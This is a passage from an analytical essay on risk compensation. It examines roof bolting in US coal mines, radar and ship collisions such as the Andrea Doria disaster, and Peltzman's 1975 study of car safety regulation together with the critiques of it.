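Companies also used the gain to widen working places and raise output. A mining industry committee wrote in 1954 that both changes soon followed once bolts had turned "bad top" into "good top". Wider openings are harder to support. In 1968 four men died at a Colorado mine when an intersection collapsed. Miners had cut it 41 feet wide and supported it with 5-foot bolts. Edward Thomas, the Bureau's chief advocate of bolting, had warned in 1951 that rising output was leading mining men to think they could "cast aside" established rules of good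 practice.

According to Mark, operators spent money on roof support until they found the risk of a fall acceptable. In a competitive industry, a better kind of support would then give them the same safety for less money. This is close to Wilde's risk homeostasis, except that the company sets the target and the miners bear most of the physical risk.

Falls of bolted roof killed few people at first, which weakens this account. They killed five miners in 1955, as many as in the previous seven years combined, but roof falls of all kinds were still killing more than 100 a year. Inadequate bolting therefore can't have been the main reason for the high death rate in the mid-1950s. By 1968 it mattered more. Large roof collapses killed 18 of the 61 men who died in roof falls at larger mines that year, and in all but one of those collapses the bolts were too short, too weak or too few. In one collapse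 that killed three men, nobody had set any posts, and the investigators thought the crew had trusted the bolts too much.

Coal prices and production were also falling in the 1950s, and the miners' union worked with the largest companies to raise wages, which pushed mines to mechanize faster. A federal safety law passed in 1952 was weak. Mark therefore thinks it unreasonable to blame bolting for the loss of safety, and without bolts the death rate might have risen further.

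The evidence leaves the size of risk compensation's effect very uncertain. By 1968, 69 percent of underground coal was mined under bolted roofs. By the Bureau's ratio, that should have cut the death rate by 56 percent. But about 55 percent of deaths were among miners beyond the last support. If bolts did nothing for them, even perfect bolts would have cut the rate by only about 31 percent. The rate at the larger mines may have fallen by up to 24 percent. The shortfall could therefore be anywhere from a quarter of the expected reduction to all of it, and inexperience and economic pressure must account for some of it. Risk compensation occurred at the mines Kelly visited, but nobody has shown that it was the largest cause of the national stall.

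Bolting also exposed miners to silica dust, which scars the lungs, and this harm doesn't appear in the roof-fall figures. Drilling into the roof without water produced up to 200 times the recommended level of dust. Metal miners routinely drilled with water to keep the dust down. Thomas admitted that the Bureau had treated dust as secondary in the first coal trials because it wanted to prove that bolts worked, and that habits were then hard to change. In 1957 only 8 percent of the mines using bolts drilled with water, and nearly half had no protection except respirators.

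### The 1969 Act

On 20 November 1968, gas and coal dust exploded at Consolidation Coal's Farmington mine in West Virginia and killed 78 men. Congress responded with the Federal Coal Mine Health and Safety Act of 1969, which required every mine to have a roof control plan suited to its rock and mining method. The Bureau of Mines had to approve each plan, and its inspectors could enforce it. The new rules also covered bolt length, bolt spacing and tunnel width, and banned work under unsupported roof.

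The Bureau had recommended such plans since the 1920s, and had counted how many mines adopted them and how few followed them. Mines also already had bolts, but they now installed more of them. The number installed per ton of coal mined under bolts rose from 0.23 in 1968 to at least 0.32 in 1973. An Alabama company said its supply costs had risen by 25 percent because it was installing more and longer bolts.

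By 1975–76 a miner was a third as likely to die in a roof fall as in 1968, and within a decade of the Act the death rate had fallen by 75 percent. The risk of dying while breaking a basic rule fell by about four-fifths, and while following the rules by about half. Some of the second drop came from canopies, steel covers that protect the operators of mining machines, which the Bureau began to require in 1972. Mark attributes most of the rest to heavier use of existing methods, especially denser bolting. Mark, Pappas and Barczak (2011), in *Current trends in reducing ground fall accidents in US coal mines*, also conclude that new technology was not the main cause.

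This is the best evidence that mines could have been much safer in the 1950s and 1960s with the bolts they already had. It doesn't show that risk compensation caused the whole shortfall in safety, since many mines had also supported their roofs poorly when they used timber.

The decline of small mines explains little of the improvement. Their share of hours worked fell from 10 percent in 1968 to less than 4 percent in 1975–76. If small and large mines had each kept their 1968 death rates, this shift would have lowered the national rate by only about 14 percent. Gradual learning doesn't explain the improvement well either, because the rate fell so suddenly.

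The law's effect is harder to separate from that of the disaster that led to it. Inspectors in two of the Bureau's districts carried out only about a quarter of the required inspections in 1970. In Mining Monthly's *Rock doctor diagnoses roof bolting*, Mark said he was surprised that death rates had dropped sharply before the law was fully in force, and concluded that the industry had regulated itself once ideas about acceptable risk changed. Disasters can make mine operators more careful. Gowrisankaran, He and colleagues (2015), in *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining*, found that in the second year after a disaster, accident rates at other mines in the same state were 18 to 80 percent lower. The extra care lowered productivity by 11 percent.

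But there had been many disasters before Farmington. Aldrich's *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970* describes how six explosions killed 276 men in 1940 and led to federal mine inspections the next year. Yet the death rate from falls of roof and walls stayed between about 0.6 and 1.0 per million hours from 1900 to 1968. After the 1969 Act it fell to about 0.15 within eight years and didn't go back up. Fear after Farmington probably started the improvement, and the enforceable plans are the most likely reason it lasted.

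### Why a binding minimum can protect a safety gain

A company that kept its bolts close together while its rivals spaced theirs farther apart would pay more to produce each ton. Preventing deaths did not necessarily save it much money. Aldrich notes that between the world wars, small companies paid essentially the same accident insurance premium whatever their safety record. A binding minimum for bolting makes every company bear the cost, so the careful ones are at less of a disadvantage. It also stops an operator from removing a bolt from each row just because the roof has held so far.

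When rules set a minimum standard, better equipment is more likely to add to safety than to replace an older precaution. In 2002 Mark thought that new types of bolts were having little overall effect. But between 2005 and 2013, mines increased their use of cable bolts from about one million a year to more than four million. These bolts are flexible, so miners can install long ones in low tunnels. Over the same years, the number of large roof falls dropped by 70 percent while underground output stayed about the same, which is almost the reverse of what happened in the 1950s. Mines also improved their methods of removing pillars during this period, so cable bolts may not explain the whole drop.

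A minimum standard works less well against risks that its writers did not foresee. In the late 1970s, mines began to use remote-controlled cutting machines, which could cut 40 feet into the coal instead of 20 before the crew stopped to install bolts. Their operators no longer had to sit in a protective cab and could stray past the last row of bolts. At first, mines that made deeper cuts seemed to have more deaths under unbolted roof. The difference had disappeared by the late 1990s, when many roof control plans required miners to stay behind the last two rows of bolts. Some plans were inadequate. Mark and colleagues found that many of the miners who died while removing pillars before 2002 had been following their mine's plan.

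### Roof-fall deaths since 2016

In 2016, for the first time, no miner died in a roof fall in an American bituminous coal mine, the type that produces nearly all of the country's underground coal. There were no such deaths in 2018, 2019 or 2020 either. These figures don't include falls from the walls and face of a mine, which killed seven coal miners between 2016 and 2020.

Roof falls have killed a few more miners since then. One died in May 2021 after standing 4 feet beyond the last bolts during an unapproved 60-foot cut. The West Virginia Office of Miners' Health, Safety and Training's *Fatal Accident Summaries* list one roof-fall death in the state in September 2024 and another in April 2026. The *Fatality Reports* of the federal Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), which now enforces the law, had classed no other 2026 death in an American coal mine as a roof fall by late November.

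That miner was setting posts at the Panther Eagle mine when a slab of rock 5 feet long fell on him. MSHA's *April 2, 2026 Fatality* report found that he was under unsupported roof. Crews had made two cuts, 29 and 36 feet wide, where the roof control plan allowed 12, and the cutting machine had damaged two roof bolts. The foreman had not dealt with the problem during that shift's inspection. The mine had a binding standard, and the crew had reviewed parts of it that afternoon, but nobody made sure they followed it.

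In July 2025, MSHA proposed a rule that would end its district managers' power to require mines to add precautions to these plans. MSHA argues that this power may exceed what the law allows and raises constitutional concerns, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *MSHA Proposes Major Rule Changes to Coal Mine Safety Plan Approvals* (2025). WKMS's *Trump's mine agency wants to strip power from its own safety managers* (2025) reports that the industry expects more consistent enforcement, while critics warn that the rule would make mines more dangerous at a time when the government wants more coal. MSHA held a public hearing on the proposal in September 2026, according to its page *Roof Control and Ventilation Public Hearings* (2026).

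Mines would still need approved plans under the new rule. But a general minimum may not be enough where the rock is unusual or changes as mining advances. At the first mine Kelly described, 4-foot bolts were adequate until the mudstone grew thicker. Someone then needed the authority to require longer ones.

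## Radar and collisions between ships

Radar makes a ship safer only if the officers read it correctly and act in time, whereas a roof bolt holds up rock whether or not miners understand it. Merchant ships began to fit radar in the 1940s, and Saleh (1985) writes in *An Investigation into Marine Collisions* that many people thought it would solve the problem of collisions. But ships with working radar kept colliding, and sailors came to speak of "radar-assisted collisions". Some captains did use radar to go faster in fog, which is the usual explanation, but there is better evidence that officers misread their screens or turned the wrong way.

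### What a radar screen shows

A radar set sends out a narrow beam of radio waves and picks up the echoes. Judge Medina (1960), in *Afran Transport Co. v. the Bergechief*, described the screens of the time, on which the center represented the ship carrying the radar. Another ship appeared as a spot of light whose position showed its range (distance) and bearing (direction). The spot reappeared seven or eight times a minute as the antenna turned.

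The screen did not show where the other ship was heading, because the movement of its spot combined the movements of both ships. On a ship steaming north at 20 knots, an anchored ship straight ahead moves down the screen toward the center, and so does a ship steaming north at 10 knots. To tell them apart, an officer had to mark the spot's position several times and subtract his own ship's movement. This process, called plotting, gives the other ship's course, its speed and how close it will pass. It takes several minutes, and the result is out of date as soon as the other ship turns. Even without plotting, an officer could recognize a collision course, because the range shrinks while the bearing stays the same.

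Ships sometimes collided even after a crew had recognized the danger. *Radar, Collisions, and the Rules of the Road* (Taussig, 1949) describes a collision in fog off Virginia in 1948. The US Navy ship *Corduba* detected another ship, the *Joyce Kilmer*, 8,800 yards away. Eight minutes later the *Joyce Kilmer* was 4,000 yards away on the same bearing. The *Corduba* turned 20 degrees to the right and slowed from 11 knots to 4. At about the same time, the *Joyce Kilmer* turned left to find an anchorage. They collided eight minutes later. Nobody on the *Corduba* had kept taking bearings on the *Joyce Kilmer*. The radar would not have helped much at the end, because reflections from the waves hid anything within about 1,500 yards and steam from the ship's fog whistle blurred the whole screen.

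### Moderate speed and tight schedules

The rules of the sea had long required ships to go at a moderate speed in fog. In practice, a ship had to be able to stop within half the distance its crew could see, so that two ships meeting head-on could both stop in time. A marine engineer explained in a January 1957 article for the U.S. Naval Institute that the distance the crew could see meant the distance visible to the eye, even if radar could detect ships farther away.

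Ocean liner captains ignored the rule. The engineer had crossed the Atlantic about 200 times and could not remember a ship slowing down for fog in the open sea. He estimated that a liner at full speed would travel three or four miles before its engines could stop and reverse, so obeying the rule in thick fog would have meant barely moving. Every hour of delay cost the company thousands of dollars, and a captain who was often late would soon lose his job.

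Most of those crossings took place before ships had radar, and the engineer insisted that liners "travelled just as fast before radar". If he was right, liners could not have offset the benefit of radar by speeding up, because they were already going as fast as they could.

Slower ships had more room to speed up. Saleh lists eight possible reasons why collisions had not fallen dramatically. One is that ships with radar went faster in poor visibility, but Saleh gives no measurements. Taussig mentions a tug that used its radar to go down the Hudson River at 12 knots in dense fog, which is a clear case of risk compensation. He thought the tug "was just lucky".

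Courts also dealt with speed in fog. In the case Medina decided, two tankers collided near Portland, Maine, in 1955, when visibility was zero. The *Burgan* kept her radar on throughout but was making more than seven knots, which Medina called "grossly excessive". The captain of the *Bergechief* saw the *Burgan* on his radar but assumed she was anchored or waiting for a pilot. He switched the radar off nine minutes before the collision.

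The court blamed both ships. It held that a captain with radar must still follow the ordinary rules and must use the radar in poor visibility. Medina also repeated the court's 1956 warning that improperly used radar could give "a false sense of security" and make collisions more likely. That was a reasonable reading of the cases before the court, but judges don't hear about the collisions that radar prevented.

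### The *Andrea Doria* and the *Stockholm*

On the evening of 25 July 1956, the Italian liner *Andrea Doria*, heading west to New York, collided with the Swedish liner *Stockholm*, heading east from New York to Scandinavia. Jim Austin, who was on one of the destroyers sent to help, describes the collision in *Professional Mariner*. Shipping companies had agreed on separate lanes for eastbound and westbound ships, but the lanes were only advisory, and the *Stockholm* was using the westbound one to save time and fuel.

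The *Andrea Doria* had been in fog since about 3 p.m. The captain, Piero Calamai, testified that he had slowed from 23 knots to 21.8, according to TIME's *The Italian Story*. At 10:45 p.m. his radar showed a ship about 17 miles away and slightly to the right. His officers watched it without plotting it, and expected it to pass about a mile away on the right.

The *Stockholm* was doing 18 knots with the third mate, Johan-Ernst Carstens-Johannsen, in charge of the bridge. He reported first seeing the other ship on radar at 12 miles, slightly to the left, and expected it to pass half to three-quarters of a mile away on that side. His captain had told him to keep at least a mile from other ships, but he waited to see the other ship's lights before turning.

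The ships were on nearly opposite courses, so each should have seen the other on the same side. At least one crew was wrong. Together they were closing at about 40 knots, or a nautical mile every 90 seconds, which left this much time:

| Distance apart | Time left | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 17 miles | 25 minutes | The *Andrea Doria* detects the *Stockholm* |
| 12 miles | 18 minutes | The *Stockholm* detects the *Andrea Doria*, by her mate's account |
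| 2 miles | 3 minutes | The *Stockholm* turns right |
| 1 mile | 90 seconds | The *Andrea Doria*'s officers see lights, by Calamai's account |

Calamai's reduction in speed had added less than a minute to the 25.

Calamai turned 4 degrees to the left to widen the gap. He said the ships were then three to four miles apart, while Austin says two. Even from four miles, this turn would have moved the *Andrea Doria* sideways by only about 300 yards before the ships met. A 20-degree turn at 12 miles would have moved the ship more than two miles.

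When the ships were just under two miles apart, the mate on the *Stockholm* turned 20 degrees to the right, also to widen the gap. Calamai then saw from the *Stockholm*'s lights that she was turning toward him. He ordered a hard left turn to try to cross in front of her, while the mate ordered hard right and full speed astern. The *Stockholm*'s bow cut deep into the *Andrea Doria*'s right side. The collision killed 51 people, 46 of them on the *Andrea Doria*, which sank the next morning.

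According to Francombe's *SS Andrea Doria* (2024), the inquiry ended without a finding because the shipping lines settled out of court. Austin and Francombe disagree even about the weather. Austin describes a moonlit night with good visibility around the *Stockholm*, but Francombe thinks the ship must have entered the fog at least ten minutes before the collision. If so, it was also breaking the rule on moderate speed.

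Many people at first blamed Calamai. According to a history from the Spanish navy, Armada Española (2012), the ships' course recorders, which had traced their headings that night, later helped explain what had happened. Most explanations of the two radar readings now attribute the larger mistake to the *Stockholm*, but they differ on what it was.

PBS's *The Crash of the Andrea Doria and the Stockholm* favors the theory that the mate had his radar on a 5-mile scale and thought it was on a 15-mile scale. When he saw the *Andrea Doria* at 11:06, he would have thought she was 12 miles away when she was four. The timing fits this theory, because ships 12 miles apart at 11:06 would not have met until 11:24, and the collision happened at around 11:10. But the theory depends on his having first seen her at 11:06. If he saw her earlier, she could really have been 12 miles away.

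Austin prefers the account of Captain Richard Cahill, who wrote a book on collisions. The *Stockholm*'s radar measured bearings relative to her bow, and her helmsman tended to let the bow swing, which changed the apparent bearing of the *Andrea Doria*. Cahill concluded that the *Andrea Doria* was in fact slightly to the right, and that the *Stockholm*'s mate turned toward her before he had seen her.

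The radar may also have been inaccurate. In the Encyclopedia Titanica discussion *What other seafaring and maritime disasters interest you*, a participant quotes the researcher Samuel Halpern, who cites a captain's estimate that radar bearings in the 1950s were uncertain by 4 to 5 degrees. A ship that will pass a mile away is only about 3 degrees off the bow at 17 miles, so an error of that size could make it appear on the wrong side. At four miles it would be about 14 degrees off, and the crews' readings differed too much for that error alone to explain.

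None of these explanations requires the *Andrea Doria* to have sailed faster because she had radar. The strongest case for risk compensation is that the mate let a ship he couldn't see come within two miles, closer than he might have dared without radar. But he may have trusted a wrong reading, which would be overreliance.

### Did collisions increase?

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collisions between Radar-equipped Merchant Ships* (1969) covers collisions in the fiscal years 1963 to 1967. It begins with the collision between the *Arizona* and the *Meiko Maru*. Both captains were navigating by radar "to the exclusion of the Rules of the Road", and neither was plotting the other ship. The study can help explain why radar failed to prevent such collisions, but because it includes only ships that collided, it can't show whether radar prevented more collisions than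 it caused.

Phillips (1975), in *The Avoidance of Accidents at Sea*, reports 60 collisions in the English Channel area in the eight years up to May 1963 and 94 in the next eight, an increase of 57 percent. He thought radar was quite likely responsible, because sailors were taking greater risks than the equipment allowed, and wrote that "we would do better to go back to fog horns alone."

This is weak evidence against radar because many ships already had it during the first eight years. An English court said in 1955 that one could "expect" to find it on a modern ship, as Medina's opinion notes. Phillips was comparing two periods in which ships had radar, although more ships probably had it in the second.

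Traffic also grew. Saleh gives the size of the world's merchant fleet every ten years, from 17,400 ships in 1950 to 30,600 in 1970. If the fleet grew steadily between those dates, it was about 27 percent larger midway through the second period than midway through the first. If Channel traffic grew at the same rate, collisions per ship rose by about 23 percent, an increase small enough to be due to chance.

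Even that correction may be too small. *The Circumstances of Sea Collisions* (Cockcroft, 1982) notes that researchers normally expect encounters between ships to increase with the square of traffic density, because twice as many ships each meet twice as many others. On that basis, 27 percent more traffic would produce 62 percent more encounters, and collisions per encounter would have fallen slightly.

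Channel traffic may not have grown with the world fleet, however. Saleh estimates that it fell from 400 ships a day in 1969 to 340 in 1980, while the fleet kept growing. Ships were also getting larger and faster, and Johnson thought, in *Traffic in the English Channel and Dover Strait*, that this had made narrow waters more dangerous.

Cockcroft's worldwide figures are more useful because they cover more ships and span 25 years. They exclude harbors, rivers and other inland waters. The table combines his counts of collisions between ships over 1,000 tons with fleet estimates based on Saleh's figures.

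| Years | Collisions | Ships of at least 1,000 tons (estimate) | Collisions a year per 1,000 ships |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1956–60 | 228 | 14,700 | 3.1 |
| 1961–65 | 232 | 16,500 | 2.8 |
| 1966–70 | 236 | 18,400 | 2.6 |
| 1971–75 | 217 | 20,400 | 2.1 |
| 1976–80 | 194 | 22,300 | 1.7 |

The rate per ship fell by about 44 percent. It was already falling in the 1960s, when collisions in the Channel were rising. This makes it hard to argue that radar made shipping more dangerous overall, though radar may not have caused the fall. The figures also start too late to show what happened when ships first got radar.

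We can't calculate what share of radar's safety benefit was offset by riskier sailing, because there is no good estimate of how many collisions radar would have prevented if captains had sailed as before. But it must have prevented considerably fewer than it should have. Cockcroft had details of 732 collisions from after the war until the late 1970s, and 68 percent of them happened in poor visibility, where radar should have helped most.

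### Why ships with radar still collided

Cockcroft's details also suggest what went wrong. In poor visibility, 72 percent of the collisions he could classify were between ships approaching head-on or nearly so, compared with 26 percent in clear weather. In the head-on cases, "almost invariably" neither ship had turned appreciably until very late.

Higher speed makes such cases worse because it leaves less time to plot and turn. It is also the explanation that best fits risk compensation, but the evidence for it is mostly opinions like Saleh's and individual cases like the tug. A high speed in fog is not enough to show that radar was responsible, because liners had also sped through fog without it.

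Misreading the screen is better documented. The captains of the *Arizona* and the *Meiko Maru* watched their radar without plotting, as did Calamai's officers. The mate of the *Stockholm* misjudged where the *Andrea Doria* was. These officers would presumably have been more careful if they had known how unreliable their conclusions were. Better training and displays can prevent such mistakes without making anyone less willing to take risks.

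Officers could also read their radar screens correctly and still steer their ships into each other. The engineer writing for the U.S. Naval Institute imagined the *Queen Mary* and the *United States* racing toward each other, with less than 30 minutes between detection and collision. Each captain needs several minutes to work out the other's course. If one then turns away, the turn takes several more minutes to show on the other's screen, and the other captain may meanwhile turn the same way.

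Before radar, two ships in fog could usually act only on each other's fog signals until they were close. Radar let them begin maneuvering while miles apart, before they could coordinate. Ships in sight of each other could announce a turn with short blasts, but Medina pointed out that the rules allowed only fog signals when ships could not see each other. Phillips called a collision "essentially a social encounter" because it depends on two people's decisions.

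Riek (1978), in *Collision Avoidance Behaviour and Uncertainty*, reports that officers using radar or a computerized collision-avoidance system in an American ship simulator experiment made many left turns, which were not the standard maneuver and could confuse the other ship. Cockcroft found little evidence that early, large left turns had been dangerous in practice. Several collisions had happened because one ship turned right when the two would otherwise have passed safely on each other's right. The direction of a turn seems to matter less than whether the other ship has time to notice it.

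### Perrow and "normal accidents"

The sociologist Charles Perrow gave a more general explanation in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*. Its longest chapter is about accidents at sea, according to the Nautical Institute, a professional body for seafarers. Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable in systems that are complex and tightly coupled, meaning that parts interact in ways nobody foresaw and failures spread too quickly to stop. He also thought that safety devices often just let the people in charge run a system faster or in worse weather.

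SWZ Maritime (2025) writes that Perrow called shipping an "error-inducing system" in which people are especially quick to blame the operators. It adds that contracts for hiring ships have long required them to proceed "with utmost dispatch". Perrow also pointed to what Encyclopedia.com's entry on *Normal Accidents* calls "non-collision course collisions", in which ships that would have passed safely turn into each other.

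In *The limits of normal accident theory*, Hopkins replies that Perrow's theory covers only a very small category of accidents, that its main concepts are badly defined, and that it appears to be wrong in some crucial respects.

The *Andrea Doria* case supports Perrow's points about schedules and blame, since the companies wanted their ships on time and the public blamed a captain. It does not support the idea that such accidents are inevitable. The crews had up to 25 minutes to act, and no other ships were nearby. Sieg (2018), in *Remembering the Andrea Doria*, argues that the ships would not have collided if either crew had changed course or speed after seeing the other ship on radar. The fall in collisions per ship also suggests that better practices can help.

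### Training, plotting aids and separate lanes

Sieg regards overreliance on radar as a major cause of the disaster and reports that radar training became more systematic and widespread after 1956. By 1960 the US Coast Guard required new deck officers to pass a radar examination or produce a certificate from a radar school. Saleh reports that a radar certificate was later required to qualify as a second mate.

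The rules took longer to adapt to radar. An international conference in 1948 made no special provision for ships with radar, and the rules in force in 1956 did little more than warn against relying on "scanty radar information". Austin says that only the 1972 rules, which took effect in 1977, made clear what officers with radar had to do.

Meanwhile, computers took over the plotting. An automatic radar plotting aid tracks each ship on the screen and calculates its course, speed and how close it will pass. From 1984, new ships of 10,000 tons or more and existing tankers of 40,000 tons or more had to carry one, according to Saleh. Performance had improved dramatically with such systems in tests in an artificial environment, but Riek's simulator experiment suggests that officers with a better display still make turns that others don't expect.

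Traffic separation schemes reduce head-on meetings by putting ships traveling in opposite directions into separate lanes with a gap between them. *Reversal of the Traffic Flow in the Dover Strait* reports that the scheme for the strait, the narrowest part of the English Channel, came into force in 1967 and that some ships did not follow it. In January 1971 the Peruvian freighter *Paracas* ignored the recommended route to shorten her voyage and collided with the tanker *Texaco Caribbean* in thick fog. Eight sailors died, according to HM Coastguard's *The three channel disasters that gave rise to modern Vessel Traffic Services*. The 1972 rules made the schemes compulsory.

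Cockcroft attributes most of the improvement off north-west Europe to these schemes. Worldwide, collisions per ship fell by about a third between 1966–70 and 1976–80 as the schemes spread, but radar training and traffic monitoring were also improving.

Two traffic separation schemes had been in place at the western end of the Channel since 1968, and in January 1979 the authorities widened the lanes and the gaps between them. Cockcroft, in *Collision Rate as a Danger Criterion for Marine Traffic*, counted 14 collisions between ships going in opposite directions in the area between the schemes during the 11 years before the change. There were three in the six years after it, so the yearly rate fell from 1.3 to 0.5.

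In *Dr Kwik replies*, Kwik objected that collisions are too rare for such counts to prove anything. His objection is reasonable, because a drop this large would happen by chance about one time in ten even if the danger had not changed. Kwik's model predicted more collisions after the change because more ships would cross each other's paths. Cockcroft's counts don't show that increase, but six years is a short time.

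A captain can use radar to justify going faster in fog, but separate lanes protect him from oncoming ships whether or not he understands his radar screen. They do not protect him from ships going the same way. Several ships collided while overtaking in the lanes in poor visibility, often because a third ship was in the way or somebody was not watching the radar properly.

Cockcroft also found that people were more careful where the danger was obvious. About 300 ships a day passed through the Dover Strait and sometimes more than 200 others crossed it, yet he knew of only two collisions there in 24 years between ships crossing at a broad angle. Most such collisions happened in quieter waters, where the captain was less likely to be on the bridge and the crew kept a poorer lookout.

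### Radio, electronic charts and automatic identification

Some later equipment was meant to help with the problem of two ships reacting to each other. The NTSB repeatedly urged that the law require radios that let officers on different ships talk directly. Once ships had these radios, sailors began to speak of "VHF-assisted collisions", after the radio band. Professional Mariner's *Collisions and Their Causes* says the greatest danger is that officers will keep trying to agree on how to pass until it is too late to turn.

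Large ships now also carry an automatic identification system, which broadcasts their position, course and speed, and electronic charts that continuously show the ship's position. Together, these give an officer much of the information that once took several minutes to plot. But accident figures since their introduction have been mixed. The Nautical Institute's *What's Behind Human Error?* reports that incidents involving oil tankers rose after 2003, and that the rate per ship probably rose slightly too. Automatic identification became compulsory around that time, but the figures cover more than collisions and do not show what caused the rise.

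Bad weather is still dangerous. *Maritime accidents in the estuary of the River Seine from 2009–2019* found 4.4 accidents per 10,000 ship movements in poor conditions and 2.5 in normal ones. But only one of the 75 accidents was a collision between ships under way, and the study did not compare these ships with ones that lacked modern equipment. In March 2025 the container ship *Solong* ran into the *Stena Immaculate*, a tanker anchored in the North Sea. According to the Law Gazette, both ships would have had at least two radar sets and automatic identification.

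## American car safety standards and Peltzman's 1975 study

Sam Peltzman's 1975 article *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* is the best-known attempt to show that people can offset an entire safety gain. Peltzman argued that American drivers had responded to safer cars by driving more dangerously. Other researchers soon challenged his statistics, and most of those who reworked them concluded that the safety devices had saved lives.

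### What the standards required

In 1965 the lawyer Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, a bestseller about the car industry's poor safety record. The book helped to bring about the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, according to *American society keeps a lid on the number of deaths from guns* (2024). The Act led to a new federal agency, now the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. Mashaw and Harfst write in *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference* that the agency's main job was to make rules that would force safety technology on car makers.

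The Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023) lists the main devices that the government made compulsory in new cars in the mid to late 1960s. Most of them only made a crash easier to survive: seat belts for all occupants, a padded instrument panel, a windshield that resisted penetration and a steering column that absorbed energy instead of being pushed into the driver's chest. The list also includes a dual braking system, which could prevent a crash because a leak in one half would leave the other half working.

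Car makers had to install seat belts from 1968, but nobody had to wear them. Supporters predicted that the belt standards would cut the death rate of car occupants by 10 to 25 percent by 1972, according to the Cato Institute. *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research* (Maheshri and Winston, 2026) reports that crash tests of the time suggested wearing a belt reduced the risk of death by 45 percent. If so, a 25 percent fall would have required more than half of occupants to wear belts, and as late as 1985 only 19 percent of Americans did. Belts would therefore have saved fewer lives than the more hopeful supporters predicted, even if nobody had driven any differently.

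Peltzman looked at all the devices together and took the engineering studies to imply that road deaths would have been 20 percent higher without them. The devices were therefore expected to cut deaths by one-sixth. About 54,600 people died on American roads in 1972, so the devices should have been saving nearly 11,000 lives a year.

### Why drivers might give up the gain

Peltzman assumed that drivers trade safety against other things they want. A driver who goes faster or overtakes more often gets home sooner but is more likely to crash. Peltzman called this "driving intensity". The harm a driver can expect from it depends on how likely a crash is and how bad it would be. A padded instrument panel makes a crash less harmful, so in his model drivers respond by driving more intensely.

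Henderson gives an example in Econlib of the reverse effect, in which less protection led to more careful driving. On a family trip in the early 1990s, his young daughter wanted to undo her seat belt to get a book from the back of the car. He let her, but slowed down from between 65 and 70 mph to 55 and watched the road more carefully. Economists also like to imagine a sharp spike in the middle of every steering wheel, which would presumably make everyone drive very gently. Some credit the idea to Gordon Tullock and others to Armen Alchian.

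In both examples, the driver can't overlook the danger. Few people know what is inside their steering column, and a driver who hasn't noticed that the car is safer has no reason to speed up. Peltzman's argument therefore applies better to seat belts, at least among people who wear them, than to the hidden devices.

The extra crashes also kill people outside the car, whom padding and belts do nothing to protect. In this invented example, the devices make an occupant 20 percent less likely to die in a crash, but drivers then have 19 percent more crashes of every kind:

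| | Occupants killed | Pedestrians killed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No devices | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Devices, same driving | 64 | 20 | 84 |
| Devices, 19 percent more crashes | 76 | 24 | 100 |

The offset share is 1, because the total has returned to its original level. But occupants are still slightly safer than before, and pedestrians, who gained nothing from the devices, are worse off. Peltzman reported much the same pattern for the United States.

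In this example, drivers would need to have nearly a fifth more serious crashes per mile to cancel an expected gain of about one-sixth.

### How Peltzman estimated the effect

To measure the response, Peltzman needed to estimate how many people would have died without the standards. He fitted a statistical model to American death rates from 1947 to 1965, before the federal standards, and used it to project the rates for 1966 to 1972 without them. He treated the difference between the actual and projected rates as the effect of regulation.

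His model explained the death rate with six variables: the cost of having an accident, people's earnings, alcohol consumption, driving speed, the share of driving-age people who were young, and a steady trend over time. People who earn more have more reason to hurry, because their time is worth more, but they also have more to lose in a crash. The trend stands in for other gradual changes, such as better roads and medical care.

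If the standards led people to drive faster, including speed in the projection would have made regulation look better than it was, because higher speeds would have raised the projected death rate as well as the actual one. Including speed therefore can't explain why Peltzman found such a large offset.

Peltzman measured deaths per mile driven, which leaves out any extra driving that people did because cars felt safer. His model could detect drivers taking less care, but not an increase in driving comparable to the expansion of mining that followed the Davy lamp.

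The actual death rate was close to the projection. Peltzman wrote that the result he could put forward "most confidently" was that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate". Somewhat fewer occupants died than the model projected, but more pedestrians did, and there were more nonfatal accidents. He thought this pattern was to be expected if drivers were taking more risks, since seat belts could increase pedestrian deaths only by changing how people drive.

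Peltzman was more careful in *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), a longer version published the same year. There he found the evidence broadly consistent with some increase in risk-taking since regulation began, which is a weaker claim than that drivers had offset all of the safety gains.

Changed driving was also only part of Peltzman's explanation. He complained that the engineering studies ignored the demand for safety that would have existed without regulation. Some states had required belts before the federal government did, and car buyers might have paid for other devices without any law. If many cars would have had these devices anyway, the federal standards may have achieved little even if drivers behaved exactly as before. So even if his estimate was right, the offset share, which counts only changed behavior, could have been well below 1. Peltzman (2007), in *Regulation and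 the Wealth of Nations*, makes the same point about regulation in general, arguing that ordinary progress often produces the intended benefits, though more slowly and quietly. People who cite the 1975 article as proof that drivers wiped out the whole gain tend to leave out this part of his explanation.

The article soon became famous. Business Week featured it in June 1975, according to Reason's *Spotlight* (1976). In Cafe Hayek's *What Peltzman Found*, the economist Russ Roberts says the results were "shocking (and distasteful)" to safety researchers, who had confidently predicted far fewer deaths without allowing for any change in how people drove.

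### The critics

*Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* (1976) contains one of the first detailed attacks on the study, by H. C. Joksch, along with Peltzman's reply. Joksch argued that Peltzman had chosen some variables arbitrarily, left out important factors, and used some variables that were correlated with one another. When he reconstructed the equations, he found them so unstable that he considered them useless for prediction, which is what Peltzman had used them for. Peltzman had also compared different places at the same time, and Joksch found that these comparisons disagreed with the national model about the effect of important factors. Joksch also built a mock model of pedestrian deaths to show how easy it is to misuse a trend.

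Leon Robertson focused on the people outside the car. Peltzman had counted motorcyclists along with pedestrians, and Americans were buying far more motorcycles in those years, so more riders would have died even if car drivers had not changed. In *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, Robertson (1977) adjusted the model to account for which deaths involved cars and which involved motorcycles, and removed variables he thought were poor proxies. In the revised model, regulation appeared to have reduced deaths and had no effect on pedestrians.

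The extra deaths among people outside cars were Peltzman's best evidence that drivers had become more reckless. If those deaths came from the growth of motorcycling, the national figures contain little evidence that driving changed.

Robertson also cited studies in which belts and other required features had substantially reduced deaths among occupants in crashes. These studies do less damage to Peltzman's argument, because he agreed that the devices made crashes more survivable. He claimed that there were more crashes, which can't be tested by studying crashes alone. Robertson's statement that nobody had found riskier driving in the regulated cars is more relevant, although people who buy new cars may differ from people who drive old ones.

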